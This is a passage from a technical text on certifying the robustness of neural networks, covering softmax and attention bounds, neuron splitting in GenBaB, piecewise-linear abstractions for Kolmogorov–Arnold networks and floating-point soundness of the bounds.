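Its logarithm is $x_1$ minus the logarithm of an affine function, which is convex, and the exponential of a convex function is also convex. The chords now cover the intervals of the scores, which in the example are half as wide as the intervals of the differences. A variant, LSE*, first subtracts the score with the largest midpoint from all the others. The chords then cover wider intervals, but the exponential is flatter there, which helps when one weight dominates. In the tests on random scores, LSE was better when the largest weight averaged up to about 0.8, and LSE* was better when it averaged about 0.9 or more.

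For three scores in [−1, 1], the bounds have the following heights at the centre of the box, where the true weight is 0.333.

| Bounds on one weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.063 | 0.787 |
| Composed lines | 0.117 | 0.907 |
| ER | 0.117 | 0.701 |
| LSE | 0.216 | 0.540 |

The table also ranks the tangent planes at the centre by volume, because each has the same height there as its curved bound.

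### What the ordering covers

Wei and colleagues prove, for any number of scores and at every point of the box, that

$$L^{\mathrm{lin}} \le L^{\mathrm{ER}} \le p_1 \le U^{\mathrm{LSE}} \le U^{\mathrm{ER}} \le U^{\mathrm{lin}},$$

where "lin" marks the composed lines. The remaining comparison, $L^{\mathrm{ER}} \le L^{\mathrm{LSE}}$, is proved only for two scores. In that case the log-sum-exp has a single variable, so a chord can bound it directly. $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$ is then a weighted harmonic mean of $\underline p$ and $\overline p$, and $L^{\mathrm{LSE}}$ is the geometric mean with the same weights, which is never smaller. With more scores the ER lower bound is sometimes the higher one, though rarely in the tests.

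For two scores, softmax is the sigmoid of $x_1 - x_2$, so a verifier should use the tangents and chords for S-shaped functions instead of either of the bounds above. If the difference lies in [−2, 2], the true value at the centre is 0.5. The LSE bounds there are 0.324 and 0.665, while the sigmoid's steep pair gives 0.473 and 0.527.

The ordering holds for the curved bounds, but tangent planes to two of them can cross. A verifier that uses planes can therefore get a tighter bound from the looser curve on some inputs.

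### Results with tangent planes

Wei and colleagues tested the planes on three adversarially trained attention networks for handwritten digits. They placed the tangent point at the centre of the box. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images certified when each pixel could change by up to 0.02.

| Network (accuracy) | Composed lines | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
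| Medium (98.2%) | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Large (99%) | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |

LSE* was the best of the four methods at all three perturbation sizes in the experiment. By the paper's count, all four together certified 56 more cases than LSE* alone, a gain of about 2 percent.

The improvement was much smaller on a transformer that classifies film reviews. At the largest perturbation the composed lines certified 26.4 percent and LSE 28.2 percent, and at the two smallest, all methods gave the same result. Something other than softmax evidently limited the verifier there. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tunes the planes for the products in attention, and describes the softmax bounds as complementary to its own.

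The curved bounds are also useful without tangent planes, if a convex solver handles the rest of the problem. Wei and colleagues used them to limit how bad the averaged predicted probabilities of five classifiers of digits could become. They measured this by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which averaged 0.105 on unaltered images. For pixel changes of up to 0.008, they proved with the composed lines that this average stays below 0.265. LSE* lowered the bound to 0.251, but the solver needed 92 seconds per image instead of 11.

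### GaLileo: one plane anchored at a corner

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid the intermediate steps. Their lower plane passes through the corner of the score box where the weight is smallest, and is exact there. For each score, they use either the function's own slope at that corner or the slope of the chord along the edge that starts there, whichever makes the plane rise less. The upper plane starts from the opposite corner. Because the method treats each score separately, it has about $2K$ slopes to choose, instead of up to $3^K$ combinations of cases.

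The printed formulas are not always sound. Suppose there are two scores, $x_1$ in [1, 2] and $x_2$ in [−2, −1]. The lower plane starts at the corner (1, −1), where the weight of $x_1$ is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Moving either score alone to its other end raises the weight to $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, so the plane's slopes are 0.072 in size. At (2, −2) the plane therefore reaches 0.881 + 0.072 + 0.072 = 1.024, which is above the true weight of 0.982. The proof assumes that a change in one score raises the weight least when the other scores are at the starting corner. This is false for softmax once the weight exceeds one half, because the weight is already levelling off.

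GaLileo's reported radii are up to 3.24 times as large as those of the 2020 verifier, with similar running times. The largest gains were on six-layer models for Yelp reviews, while the gain on three-layer SST models was at most 9 percent. GaLileo's radii are not certificates unless the code that computed them used different slopes.

### From separate weights to a weighted sum

An attention layer uses its weights only to add up value vectors, so what the verifier needs at this point is a lower bound on

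$$c_1 p_1 + c_2 p_2 + \dots + c_K p_K,$$

where the coefficients $c_j$ come from the values and the later layers. Take three scores in [−1, 1] again, with coefficients 0, 1 and 2. Each weight is at least 0.0634, so bounding the weights separately gives 0.0634 + 2 × 0.0634 = 0.190.

This ignores that the weights add up to 1. Wei and colleagues credit Bonaert and colleagues, who developed the verifier DeepT, with recognizing the value of enforcing that constraint, which the 2020 verifier did not use. With the constraint, the sum is smallest when the first weight is at its maximum of 0.787 and the third is at its minimum of 0.063, which leaves 0.150 for the second. The bound rises to 0.276.

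It is still too low, because those three weights cannot occur together. The first weight reaches 0.787 only when both other scores are −1, which makes the other two weights equal.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact minimum over the score box. Let $y_j = e^{x_j}$, which lies between $L_j = e^{l_j}$ and $U_j = e^{u_j}$. The weighted sum becomes

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

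**The minimum lies at a corner.** Hold all the $y_j$ fixed except $y_i$. Then $R$ has the form $(c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D)$, where $A$ and $D$ collect the other terms, and its derivative is

$$\frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

The sign does not depend on $y_i$, so $R$ only rises, only falls or stays constant as $y_i$ moves across its interval. From any minimizing point, we can therefore move $y_i$ to one end of its interval without raising $R$. Doing this for each coordinate in turn gives a corner that also minimizes $R$.

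**Only K + 1 corners matter.** A box has $2^K$ corners, too many to try. Let $\rho$ be the minimum. For every $y$ in the box $R(y) \ge \rho$, and multiplying by the positive denominator gives

$$\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\, y_j \ge 0,$$

with equality at a minimizing point. That point therefore also minimizes the left-hand side, in which every coordinate has its own separate term. If $c_j < \rho$, the term is smallest at $U_j$. If $c_j > \rho$, it is smallest at $L_j$. If the two are equal, the choice makes no difference.

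So once the coefficients are in increasing order, the first $m$ scores are at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, for some $m$ from 0 to $K$. The candidates are

$$\tau_m = R(U_1, \dots, U_m,\; L_{m+1}, \dots, L_K),$$

and the smallest is the exact minimum. Running totals give all the candidates in one sweep, so sorting takes most of the time and the cost grows as $K \log K$. (Subtracting the largest upper end from all scores first prevents overflow and changes none of the ratios.)

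In the example, $L_j = 0.368$ and $U_j = 2.718$ for every score.

| $m$ | Scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −1, −1) | 0.320 |
| 2 | (1, 1, −1) | 0.595 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.320. To find the maximum, the verifier negates the coefficients, repeats the calculation and negates the result, which gives 1.680.

Most of the advantage over planes in this example comes from knowing the coefficients. The LSE tangent planes at the centre of the box give a lower bound of 0.165 on the weighted sum, which is looser than the bound from constants. Moving the tangent point to the corner (1, −1, −1) raises the bound to 0.315, almost the exact value. As with GELU and products, a verifier that tunes the tangent point for the network's output could recover most of the lost tightness, and it would still have planes to substitute back through earlier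 layers.

### Experiments with exact minimization

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the method into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN, which uses CROWN to compute the score intervals. They tested it on small attention models that divide an image of a handwritten digit into patches, or tokens. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that were certified. The binary models distinguish only 0 from 1.

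| Task | Largest pixel change | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

On the binary task with 16 tokens at 0.03, the average lower bound on the margin rose from −8.3 to 2.4. With all ten digits it rose from −30.8 to −7.4, but a negative lower bound doesn't prove that the margin is positive. Telling 0 from 1 is one of the easiest tasks in image classification, so the ten-digit rows are a better guide to what the method can do on harder problems.

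The gains were also smaller on complete transformer blocks, which add a residual connection (a path that carries the input around the attention layer) and a feed-forward part. For these blocks, Rezazadeh and Davoodi computed both the CROWN bound and the Vertex-CROWN bound for every competing class and kept the higher one. The percentages count misclassified images as uncertified.

| Images and model | Largest pixel change | Accuracy | CROWN | Better of the two |
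|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, larger model | 0.01 | 70.8 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Clothing, larger model | 0.02 | 70.8 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Clothing, smaller model | 0.02 | 67.2 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| Photographs in grey | 0.01 | 34.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The exact minimization takes almost no time. In a test on a digit model with a complete block, it took 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds per image. CROWN alone took 0.11 seconds, and nearly all the rest went into computing the bounds on scores, values and later layers that the method needs as input.

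Rezazadeh and Davoodi also compared the softmax bounds on random attention problems. With four scores, exact minimization certified 18.0 percent of the cases and the LSE bounds certified 12.8 percent. A reimplementation of GaLileo, whose original code is not public, certified 16.5 percent. With 32 or more scores, neither exact minimization nor LSE certified anything, although the exact bounds were about a fifth closer to the best attack than the LSE bounds.

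α-CROWN, which tunes its lines, is a stronger competitor than plain CROWN. On a small attention block with four tokens, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5 percent of 24 cases and α-CROWN 50 percent. On a block with a residual connection, α-CROWN led by 41.0 to 33.7 percent at a perturbation of 0.03 and trailed by 6.7 to 16.3 percent at 0.05. The abstract's statement that Vertex-CROWN consistently matches or outperforms α-CROWN is therefore too strong, but Vertex-CROWN was 30 to 100 times faster.

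### What independent intervals leave out

Vertex-Softmax computes the exact minimum of the weighted sum over the score intervals, so no sound method that uses only the coefficients and these intervals can return a higher lower bound. In a real network, though, the scores are all functions of the same input, and they may never jointly take the values that give this minimum.

If the three scores in the example always move together, every weight is 1/3 and the weighted sum is always 1, but Vertex-Softmax still returns a lower bound of 0.320. Part of this looseness is avoidable because subtracting the first score from all of them leaves softmax unchanged. A verifier can bound the differences by back-substitution, run the same algorithm on their ranges, and keep the higher of the two results. This gives exactly 1 when the scores move together and 0.320 again when they are independent.

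The values also vary with the input. Vertex-CROWN replaces each coefficient with its lower bound. This is sound because the weights are never negative, but it ignores any connection between a token's score and its value. Vertex-CROWN also minimizes separately for each query, even though there may be no single input that is worst for all of them. It returns a number instead of a plane, so back-substitution stops there and no terms can cancel with those from the residual connection.

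Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured how much each of these losses contributes on tiny test problems. For a single query, exact minimization improved on the LSE bounds by 0.048 but left a gap of 0.205 to the true minimum. The bounds on the values accounted for 0.157 of that gap, and treating the scores as independent accounted for the other 0.048. For two queries with a residual connection, the gain was 0.168 and the remaining gap was 0.379, of which 0.151 came from minimizing each query separately.

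Shared dependence is easier to keep in a richer description of the possible values. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) encloses softmax in sets described by polynomials in a common list of variables. For three scores it uses

$$p_1 = \sigma(-\mathrm{LSE}), \qquad \mathrm{LSE} = d_2 + \log\bigl(1 + e^{d_3 - d_2}\bigr),$$

where LSE now covers only the two differences, without the constant 1. Every nonlinear step then has a single input. All the weights depend on the same variables, so when the verifier subtracts one weight from another, it keeps the fact that one must fall as the other rises.

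## Finding the loosest operation and splitting its range

When a proof fails on a network that combines activations, products, normalization and softmax, the verifier returns a single negative number. This number doesn't show which operation lost the most precision, but the verifier can trace the loss using quantities it has mostly computed already.

### Tracing the loss

Back-substitution ends with a linear function $B(x)$ of the input that never exceeds the margin $h(x)$. Concretization finds its minimum at a corner $x^*$ of the input box. The next step is to run the network on $x^*$. If the margin there is zero or negative, the property is false and no tightening will help. Otherwise, the loss at $x^*$ is exactly

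$$h(x^*) - B(x^*) = \sum_j |a_j|\, g_j.$$

Here $a_j$ is the coefficient of operation $j$ when back-substitution replaces it, and $g_j$ is the distance at $x^*$ between the operation's true output and the line that replaces it. Each replacement lowers the expression's value at $x^*$ by $|a_j|\,g_j$, and substituting the affine layers doesn't change it.

For the earlier score difference $7\sigma(z_1) - \sigma(z_2)$ with the steep lines on both neurons, the two terms are 0.382 and 0.027, so the first neuron accounts for 93 percent of the loss.

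Choosing which neuron to split by the width of its input interval alone can lead to the wrong choice. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) give an example with two ReLUs of equal weight. One has the interval [−2, 18] and the input 8 at $x^*$, where its upper line is 1.0 too high. The other has the interval [−4, 4] and the input 0 at $x^*$, where its upper line is 2.0 too high. Splitting the second ReLU removes twice as much error, although its interval is narrower. Their verifier ranks ReLUs by combining the coefficient with the gap between the ReLU and its upper line at $x^*$, and they report smaller search trees and shorter running times than with established rules.

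The sum describes only the present lines at one input. Better lines move $x^*$, and an early operation with a small term of its own may be the reason why later intervals are wide. The full procedure therefore adds an experiment:

1. For each operation, record the input interval, the largest gap between its two lines, the coefficient $a_j$ and the gap $g_j$ at $x^*$.
2. Add up the terms $|a_j|\,g_j$ by layer and by type of operation.
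3. Starting with the largest total, replace the input intervals of one group by the ranges observed on many sampled inputs. Redraw its lines, recompute everything after it, and note how far the output bound moves. Then restore the group and go on to the next.

The bounds in step 3 show roughly how much better intervals at that point could help. These bounds are not proven, because samples can miss extreme values.

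### Three causes and their remedies

A wide input interval is the easiest cause of looseness to recognize. If the recorded interval is much wider than the range observed on samples, earlier operations introduced the looseness, and the operation's input needs a tighter bound. If the observed values fill the interval, the verifier has to split it.

Comparing a line with the hull shows whether the line was a poor choice. No sound lower line can go above the lower hull, the largest convex function that is nowhere above the operation. The distance between the operation and its hull at $x^*$ is therefore unavoidable on that interval, and the rest of the gap comes from the choice of line. In the example, the lower hull meets the sigmoid at $z_1 = -2$, so the whole gap of 0.382 is avoidable, and the tangent at −2 removes it. The upper line for $z_2$ already meets the upper hull at 0, so only a narrower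 interval can reduce its gap of 0.027.

If the intervals match the samples and the lines lie on the hull but the gap is still large, the likely cause is lost correlation. In the earlier decomposition of SiLU on [−2, 2], for example, the lower plane is 0.762 too low at $x = 0$, although both factors have exact intervals and no sound plane over the rectangle is higher there. Bounding the two operations as one function fixes this.

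Decomposition is not always at fault. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify neural networks that steer physical systems. For a model of a unicycle, whose motion involves speed times the cosine of the heading, they compared planes for the whole product with planes for its parts. After 15 time steps, the decomposed version gave a set of possible states with 3.3 times less volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Speed and heading are separate variables, so splitting the product into its parts loses little. (The set has four dimensions, so a factor of 3.3 in volume is only about 1.35 per dimension.)

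A network can also have several of these losses at once. In an appendix to the BuFFeT paper, Liu and colleagues tested two improvements, the LSE bound for softmax and BuFFeT's tuned planes for products, separately and together on a three-layer transformer that classifies film reviews. They fixed the perturbation size and measured the average change in the lower bound on the margin, relative to its original size.

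| Improvement | Gain in the lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Tighter softmax bound | 1.18% |
| Tuned product planes, 100 steps | 0.46% |
| Both | 1.61% |

The combined gain is almost 1.65 percent, the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that the two changes mostly repair different losses, since otherwise combining them would have gained little over the softmax bound alone. But the gains are tiny, and the appendix gives no upper limit from an attack, so we can't tell whether most of the looseness lies elsewhere in the model or little was left to repair.

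### What a split achieves

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes its linear bounds exact on each piece, but halving a smooth function's interval only reduces the limit on the chord's error to a quarter of its previous value. The same limit applies to the error of a tangent at the midpoint.

The actual gain can be smaller at first. On [−2, 2], the least-area lines for the sigmoid enclose an area of 0.218. Splitting at zero reduces the total only to 0.163, because the sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point and the original lines already fit well there. Halving both pieces reduces the total to 0.037, slightly less than a quarter of 0.163.

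To find how many pieces a given error requires, divide an interval of width $w$ into $k$ equal parts. Each part has width $w/k$, so an error of at most $\delta$ is certain if

$$\frac{M}{8}\Bigl(\frac{w}{k}\Bigr)^2 \le \delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k \ge w\sqrt{\frac{M}{8\delta}},$$

where $M$ is again the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For GELU on [−3, 3], $M$ is 0.80, and an error of 0.01 takes 19 pieces. An error of 0.0001 takes 190, so a hundred times the accuracy costs ten times as many pieces.

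Unequal pieces are more economical. Where the second derivative is $f''(x)$, a piece can be about $\sqrt{8\delta/|f''(x)|}$ wide, so the number of pieces is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\delta}} \int_l^u \sqrt{|f''(x)|}\,dx.$$

For GELU and an error of 0.0001 this gives about 92, less than half of 190.

These counts are for one neuron. Splitting the ranges of $n$ neurons into $k$ pieces each can produce $k^n$ subproblems, so a verifier can feasibly split only a few neurons and has to choose them well.

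### Where GenBaB cuts

GenBaB first tries to prove the property with tuned linear bounds and splits only if they fail. To split, it takes an unsolved subproblem from a pool, picks a neuron, and divides the neuron's interval $[l, u]$ into $[l, p]$ and $[p, u]$. It discards every part whose new lower bound is positive and returns the others to the pool. The property is proved when the pool is empty.

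To choose the cut point $p$, Shi and colleagues minimize the total area between the lines on the two sides:

$$P(p) = \int_l^p \bigl(U_1(x) - L_1(x)\bigr)\,dx + \int_p^u \bigl(U_2(x) - L_2(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

$L_1$ and $U_1$ are the lower and upper lines on the left part, and $L_2$ and $U_2$ are those on the right. All four depend on $p$.

The midpoint can be a poor choice. The following areas assume the least-area lines on every piece.

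| Function and interval | No cut | Cut at the midpoint | Best cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid on [−2, 2] | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.151, near −1.2 or 1.2 |
| GELU on [−3, 1] | 2.31 | 0.75 | 0.33, near −0.3 |

The best cut hardly improves on the midpoint for the sigmoid, but for GELU it leaves less than half the area because it separates the long, almost flat tail from the steep rise.

Solving this problem for every split would be slow, so GenBaB prepares a lookup table for each model. The table covers intervals within [−5, 5], in steps of 0.01 for functions of one input and 0.1 for functions of two. During verification, GenBaB uses the cut point listed for the closest interval, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Any point between $l$ and $u$ gives a sound split, so an imprecise entry slows verification but can't invalidate a proof. Preparing the table took between 49 and 112 seconds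 for networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU, and about 750 seconds for LSTMs and vision transformers. A table takes 4 megabytes for functions of one input and 800 megabytes for products.

One value may feed several operations. In an LSTM, the cell state goes into a tanh and also into the product for the next time step. GenBaB therefore splits the value, which narrows the input of both operations, and chooses the cut that minimizes the sum of the areas between their linear bounds. A product has two inputs, so GenBaB can split either one, and it measures tightness by the volume between the bounding planes.

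### Which neuron to split

Computing the new output bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During the initial pass, the verifier finds linear bounds on every hidden neuron in terms of the network's input, and GenBaB stores them. For a candidate split, it recomputes only the bounding lines of the operations that directly follow the neuron, which gives a new coefficient and constant for the neuron in the output bound. GenBaB then substitutes the stored bounds for the neuron to express the output bound directly in terms of the input, and concretizes the result.

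BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops one layer before the split neuron and drops the remaining linear terms, which makes its estimate less precise. Another rule, FSB, shortlists neurons by their BaBSR scores and then tries splitting each one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classifies this as a simple form of looking ahead.

GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of other neurons after a split. This saves time but misses the narrower intervals that a split can produce in later layers. VeriNet's rule counts these indirect effects, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

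Akinwande and colleagues use the gradient instead. Their verifier, CLIPPER, measures how sensitive the output bound is to each neuron and to each state variable of the physical system, and splits where the sensitivity is highest. It can therefore split the state at an intermediate time step as well as at the start. With 96 subproblems in each case, this gave final sets of states with 1.4 to 1.7 times less volume than splitting only the initial state, but took 15 to 25 percent longer.

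### What splitting proved

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks for small colour photographs, with a limit of 300 seconds per case. Every pixel could change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. They removed cases that plain CROWN could prove or that had a known counterexample, then kept up to 100 per network. "Basic splitting" uses BaBSR's rule, extended to smooth functions, and always cuts the range at its midpoint.

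| Network (layers × neurons) | Tuned lines, no splits | Basic splitting | With GenBaB's neuron choice | With its cut points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
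| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The choice of neuron accounts for most of the gain. On the smaller tanh network, for example, it raised the number of cases proved from 34 to 48, and the cut points added one more. The cut points matter more for GELU and sine, which is consistent with the areas above. PRIMA proved none of the sigmoid and tanh cases. The effect of splitting also depends on the perturbation size. At 8/255, splitting raised the number of cases proved on a GELU network only from 34 to 35.

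VeriNet is the natural baseline for GenBaB on sigmoid and tanh, since it also splits them. On six fully connected networks for handwritten digits, VeriNet proved 279 of 600 cases and GenBaB proved 418.

The remaining models combine several kinds of operation. The specialized verifiers in the table are PROVER for LSTMs and DeepT for vision transformers.

| Models | Specialized verifier | Tuned lines, no splits | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
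|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 63 | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| Two LSTMs, photographs | 11 | 25 | – | 34 | 200 |
| Four vision transformers | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 | 300 |
| Power grid | – | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

On the vision transformers, splitting raised the number of cases proved from 22 to 242. Splitting only the ReLUs reached 235, so splitting products, softmax and normalization as well added just seven. On the power-grid problems, ReLU splits likewise produced five of the six additional proofs. A verifier should therefore split ReLUs first when a model contains them.

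GenBaB also improved on the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on their three attention networks for digits. Out of 500 images per network, it verified 450, 455 and 232, compared with 406, 358 and 206 using their bounds. On the largest network, an attack found no counterexample for 482 images, so more than half of those remain undecided.

### Replacing each activation by straight pieces

A verifier can divide every activation into straight pieces before the proof, instead of splitting during it. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) replace each activation $\psi$ with a continuous chain of straight segments $\hat\psi$ and an error bound $e$, so that $\psi(z)$ always lies within $e$ of $\hat\psi(z)$.

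The method was designed with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) in mind, which learn the shape of their activation functions during training, so every unit has a different curve. A table of rules for known activations doesn't cover these curves, and building a separate GenBaB table for each one would take a lot of computation.

The method first samples each function on a fine grid. Dynamic programming then finds the breakpoints that minimize the maximum error for one piece, two pieces and so on, reusing the solutions for shorter stretches of the curve. This produces a table of the achievable error for each number of pieces.

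Next, the method estimates how much each unit's error matters at the output. If an activation's slope never exceeds $\Lambda$ in size, and its input is off by $|z - \hat z|$, then

$$|\psi(z) - \hat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; e + \Lambda\,|z - \hat z|.$$

Applying this layer by layer, with the absolute values of the weights, bounds the output error by the weighted sum $\sum_j S_j e_j$, where $S_j$ is the output's sensitivity to error at unit $j$. The bound is loose because taking absolute values prevents errors from cancelling, but the allocation needs only the relative sizes of the $S_j$.

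The last choice is how to distribute a fixed total number of pieces. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable combination of items that fits within a limit. Suppose two units have sensitivities 8 and 1, and the error of each is $1/k^2$ with $k$ pieces. Giving each unit six pieces makes the total error, weighted by sensitivity, 9/36 = 0.25. Giving the sensitive unit eight pieces and the other four makes it 8/64 + 1/16 = 0.1875, which is 25% lower with the same twelve pieces.

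A chain of straight segments is a weighted sum of ReLUs, so existing methods for ReLU networks apply once they can handle the error allowances. Schwartz and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no decisions about which segment is active.

The optimized allocation, which averaged five pieces per unit, gave narrower output ranges than using five pieces for every unit on 10 of 13 KANs, the same range on one and wider ranges on two. On the largest of these networks, a weather model with 22,200 parameters, optimization reduced the width from 0.715 to 0.511 for inputs within 0.01 of zero. On a model for a prosthetic device, it increased the width from 0.748 to 0.792, which was wider than the 0.752 from interval arithmetic.

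Much of the remaining width comes from the error allowances. The smallest KAN is a single learned function of one variable. Its computed output range is 1.327 wide for inputs within 0.1 of zero and 1.046 wide for inputs within 0.01, although the true range of a continuous function shrinks to a point as the input interval does. Using more pieces, or concentrating them around these inputs, would reduce the excess width.

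The published ranges are also not strictly proven. Schwartz and colleagues derived a correction for the error between grid points but left it out of the code because it was negligible in the cases they checked by hand.

### Cost and reach

GenBaB decides where to split after a property has failed, so it can concentrate on the few neurons that matter for that case. It processes many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor and can stop once all are proved. The piecewise method allocates its pieces before the property is known, but it can reuse them for any number of later questions about the same network. Its solver must handle all the pieces at once, and the number of yes-or-no decisions grows in proportion to the number of pieces. On a power-flow KAN with 53,200 parameters, the solver exceeded its 1,000-second limit for all but the smallest numbers of pieces.

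No experiment compares the two methods on the same networks. SOL and SLiR need little more than a limit on a function's slope, which the learned curves in these KANs have. Either tool could therefore supply the bounding lines for a KAN, although Schwartz and colleagues state that only interval arithmetic can handle their KANs without a prior abstraction. GenBaB's neuron choice could then guide the splits. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the dynamic program could supply better cut points.

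## Checking that the bounds hold in code

The proofs so far assume exact real numbers, but programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. Rounding errors can therefore put a line that was proved sound on the wrong side of the curve. This can happen when repeated splits make an input interval very narrow. The slope of a chord is the difference between the function's values at the interval's ends, divided by the interval's width, and on a very narrow interval the rounding errors can exceed the true difference.

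### How large the errors are

*TAO* (2025) gives the standard model of floating-point rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The computed result is the exact result multiplied by $1 + \delta$, where $|\delta|$ is at most $\eta$. In single precision (32 bits) $\eta$ is $2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and in double precision (64 bits) it is about $10^{-16}$. Over $m$ steps the relative error can grow to $m\eta/(1 - m\eta)$.

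If a neuron adds 1,000 products whose absolute values sum to 50, each product goes through at most 1,000 roundings, so the total rounding error is at most about 0.003 in single precision and $6 \times 10^{-12}$ in double. A lower bound of 0.001 on a margin therefore proves little in single precision unless the program has accounted for rounding.

The model does not cover exp or tanh, whose accuracy depends on the mathematical library. A single-precision input has about four billion possible values, so a developer can compare the library's tanh with a more precise calculation at every value and record the largest error. Double precision has too many values to check this way, so the safe choice is a library that returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the result.

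Using the wrong formula can do more damage than rounding. Paulsen and Wang define GELU by the common approximation

$$0.5x\left(1 + \tanh\left[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715x^3)\right]\right),$$

which at $x = 2.7$ is about 0.0005 higher than $x\,\Phi(x)$. An upper tangent to $x\,\Phi(x)$ at that point is too low for a network that runs the approximation, by several thousand times the error of one rounding step.

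### Rounding outward

The remedy for rounding is to move every upper line up and every lower line down by a small margin. Suppose a line has slope $a$ and offset $b$, no input exceeds $R$ in absolute value, and the library's error is at most $e$. Then a margin of

$$e + 4\eta\,(|a|R + |b|)$$

comfortably covers the rounding in the offset. For the steep sigmoid line on [−2, 2], this is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in single precision, so one millionth is ample.

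Raising or lowering a line by one millionth loosens the output bound by one millionth times the size of the neuron's coefficient. These amounts add up across neurons, so for 10,000 neurons with coefficients of size 1, the bound loosens by 0.01. In double precision, a margin of $10^{-14}$ per line would loosen it by only $10^{-10}$.

Back-substitution also introduces rounding errors, which the margins on the lines do not cover. To account for them, the program can use interval arithmetic that rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, or subtract an error limit like the one for the 1,000 products. The upper bound on a reciprocal is $1/l$, so the program must round $l$ down before dividing and round the quotient up afterwards.

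### Tangent searches and tables

A bisection search for the sigmoid's upper tangent must return the end of its bracket further from the inflection point, because moving the tangent point that way raises the line at the curve's left end. Near $d^*$, where the tangent passes through the left end, rounding can still make an unsound point pass the test, so the program should require the line to clear the curve at the left end by a small amount. On [−2, 2], the line at the left end rises by about 0.255 for each unit that the tangent point moves, so a clearance of one millionth moves the point by only about four millionths.

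Even when the code chooses the safe end, rounding the offset down slightly makes the line unsound, because the gap is zero where the line touches the curve. A more robust method uses the tangent point only to choose a slope $m$, then computes the offset as the maximum of $f(x) - mx$ and rounds it up. As in SLiR, an inexact slope then makes the bound looser but keeps it sound. A small error in the location of the maximum barely changes the offset, because $f(x) - mx$ is flat there. For the sigmoid, a location error of 0.0001 changes the offset by less than $10^{-9}$, which the margin can cover.

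The formulas for these locations can also fail numerically. The tanh formula contains $\sqrt{1 - m}$, so if rounding pushes the slope $m$ just above 1, it produces NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation. Kern and colleagues limit the argument of a logarithm in SLiR to avoid a similar problem. α-CROWN's numerical failure on the LogLog networks was also a NaN.

Interpolating in a table of tangent points can be unsound even without rounding. For the sigmoid, $d^*$ is about 0.488 when the interval starts at −1 and 1.264 when it starts at −3. Linear interpolation gives 0.876 for −2, but the correct value is 0.917, so the interpolated tangent is 0.01 too low at the left end. A finer table shrinks this error, but the tangent is still too low. The program should widen the interval to the nearest table entries, since a line that is sound on a wider interval is also sound on a narrower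 one, or take only the slope from the table and recompute the offset.

### Narrow intervals, saturation and overflow

On [0, 0.0000001] the sigmoid's chord has slope 0.25. In single precision, a correctly rounded sigmoid is 0.5 at both ends, so the computed slope is 0. Computing $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ step by step gives a slope of about 0.6. On an interval of width zero, the slope calculation divides zero by zero and returns NaN.

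When the interval $[l, u]$ is narrower than a chosen width, the program should use constant bounds. For an increasing function, the lower bound is $f(l)$ rounded down and the upper bound is $f(u)$ rounded up. For GELU, the lower bound must be the function's minimum whenever the interval contains the point where it occurs. Constant bounds lose little precision on such narrow intervals. For example, the sigmoid rises by at most 0.0000025 over a width of 0.00001.

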